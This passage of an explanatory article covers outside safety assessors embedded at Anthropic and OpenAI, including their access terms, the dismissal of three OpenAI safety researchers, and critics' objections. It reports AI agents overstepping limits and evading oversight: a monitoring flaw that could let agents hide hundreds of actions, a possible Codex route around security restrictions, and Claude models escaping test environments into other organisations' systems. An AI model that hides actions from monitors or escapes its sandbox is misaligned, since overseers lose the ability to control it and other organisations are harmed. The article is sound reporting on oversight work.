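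Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, was considerably better on independence. By then Anthropic was developing three levels of access, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). At the lowest level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. At the middle level, it gets more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. The highest level, which so far only METR has, adds access much like an employee's. SecureBio started at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That might be a sensible way to build trust, but the company then decides whether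 to expand an evaluator's access and freedom to publish just after reading its criticism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations and implied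 that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different explanation in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were connected to raising concerns. They also said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

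The two accounts can't both be complete, and OpenAI has the evidence that would settle the matter. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That reflects OpenAI's reputation but doesn't establish what happened. The company may have had good grounds that it can't fairly publish about former employees. But it could have given the three researchers the specific accusation in writing, and Korbak says it didn't.

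The damage to audits is the same whoever is right. Auditors rely on employees to tell them which records to request and which official descriptions are out of date. An engineer who sees colleagues dismissed over contact with METR, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written rule on what staff may tell an assessor. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

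The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was among the four organisations it signed agreements with on 16 November.

### The November agreements

The new agreements give assessors quite different tasks and terms. The table sets them beside those at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | Main terms |
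|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Employee-level access for six people; no company veto over findings; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, attacks on safeguards, whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays; details of access and reporting were unsettled in October |
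| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against the company | Six people for four months; two public reports; contact mainly with approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in the company's own alignment tests after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
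| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's task is probably the most valuable of OpenAI's four. METR can choose its own searches and experiments, sample checkpoints, and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run, which could have revealed the message boards before July. But the task covers only one run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying the same questions. It had also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

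Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and mistakes, and a careful auditor would look for the logs anyway. But where no logs exist, readers might learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something.

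If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to have OpenAI told, particularly after the dismissals.

Money and future business also affect the assessors' independence. METR accepts no payment, though companies give it access and free use of their models. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for a firm to assess a possible future buyer.

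None of the reported terms at either company lets an assessor stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, but those inspectors report to an authority that can give the bank orders. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs adds in Global Security Mag that large banks also get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff. An embedded assessor has to persuade someone at the company to act, or rely on publicity. OpenAI says the assessments will complement its safety cases, so a serious finding could reach the company leaders who can veto a run.

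### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The main complaint about the November agreements is that they don't deliver what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who she said help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report. Korbak called Altman's wording an overpromise that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back".

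OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, selected for the safety claims that matter most. It pointed out that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also noted that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot. A team with a specific claim to check may also learn more in four months than one with an employee's access but no specific claim to check. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the promise, because employees can generally talk to colleagues without asking for approval. thezvi similarly welcomes the choice of assessors but denies that the terms amount to employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling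 its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

A narrow scope can also miss problems that nobody anticipated. Each of OpenAI's assessors examines what it and the company agreed on beforehand, and neither would have thought to include something like the July message boards in a contract. METR's freedom to set priorities within one training run partly makes up for this, but access to Slack or unplanned conversations would help more.

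### What assessors have achieved from inside

The best evidence that inside access can change something is METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, at the same time as the breach investigation. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions.

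OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. In three weeks, two people had found weaknesses in the kind of monitoring system that was supposed to catch another incident like the one in July. An ordinary test before release would probably have missed these weaknesses, because customers never use the monitoring system and a tester with only a chat window can't see it.

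Before METR had people inside Anthropic, it had to work with what the company gave it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

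METR's later study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models brought the issue to wide public attention. Boise State Public Radio links the findings to concern that companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI without people, and notes calls for new regulation. Anthropic later paused releases of new advanced models, but the order of events doesn't show that METR's study caused the pause.

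More work of this kind will need more people, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* By the end of November, METR had assessments under way or agreed at Anthropic and OpenAI, and was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.
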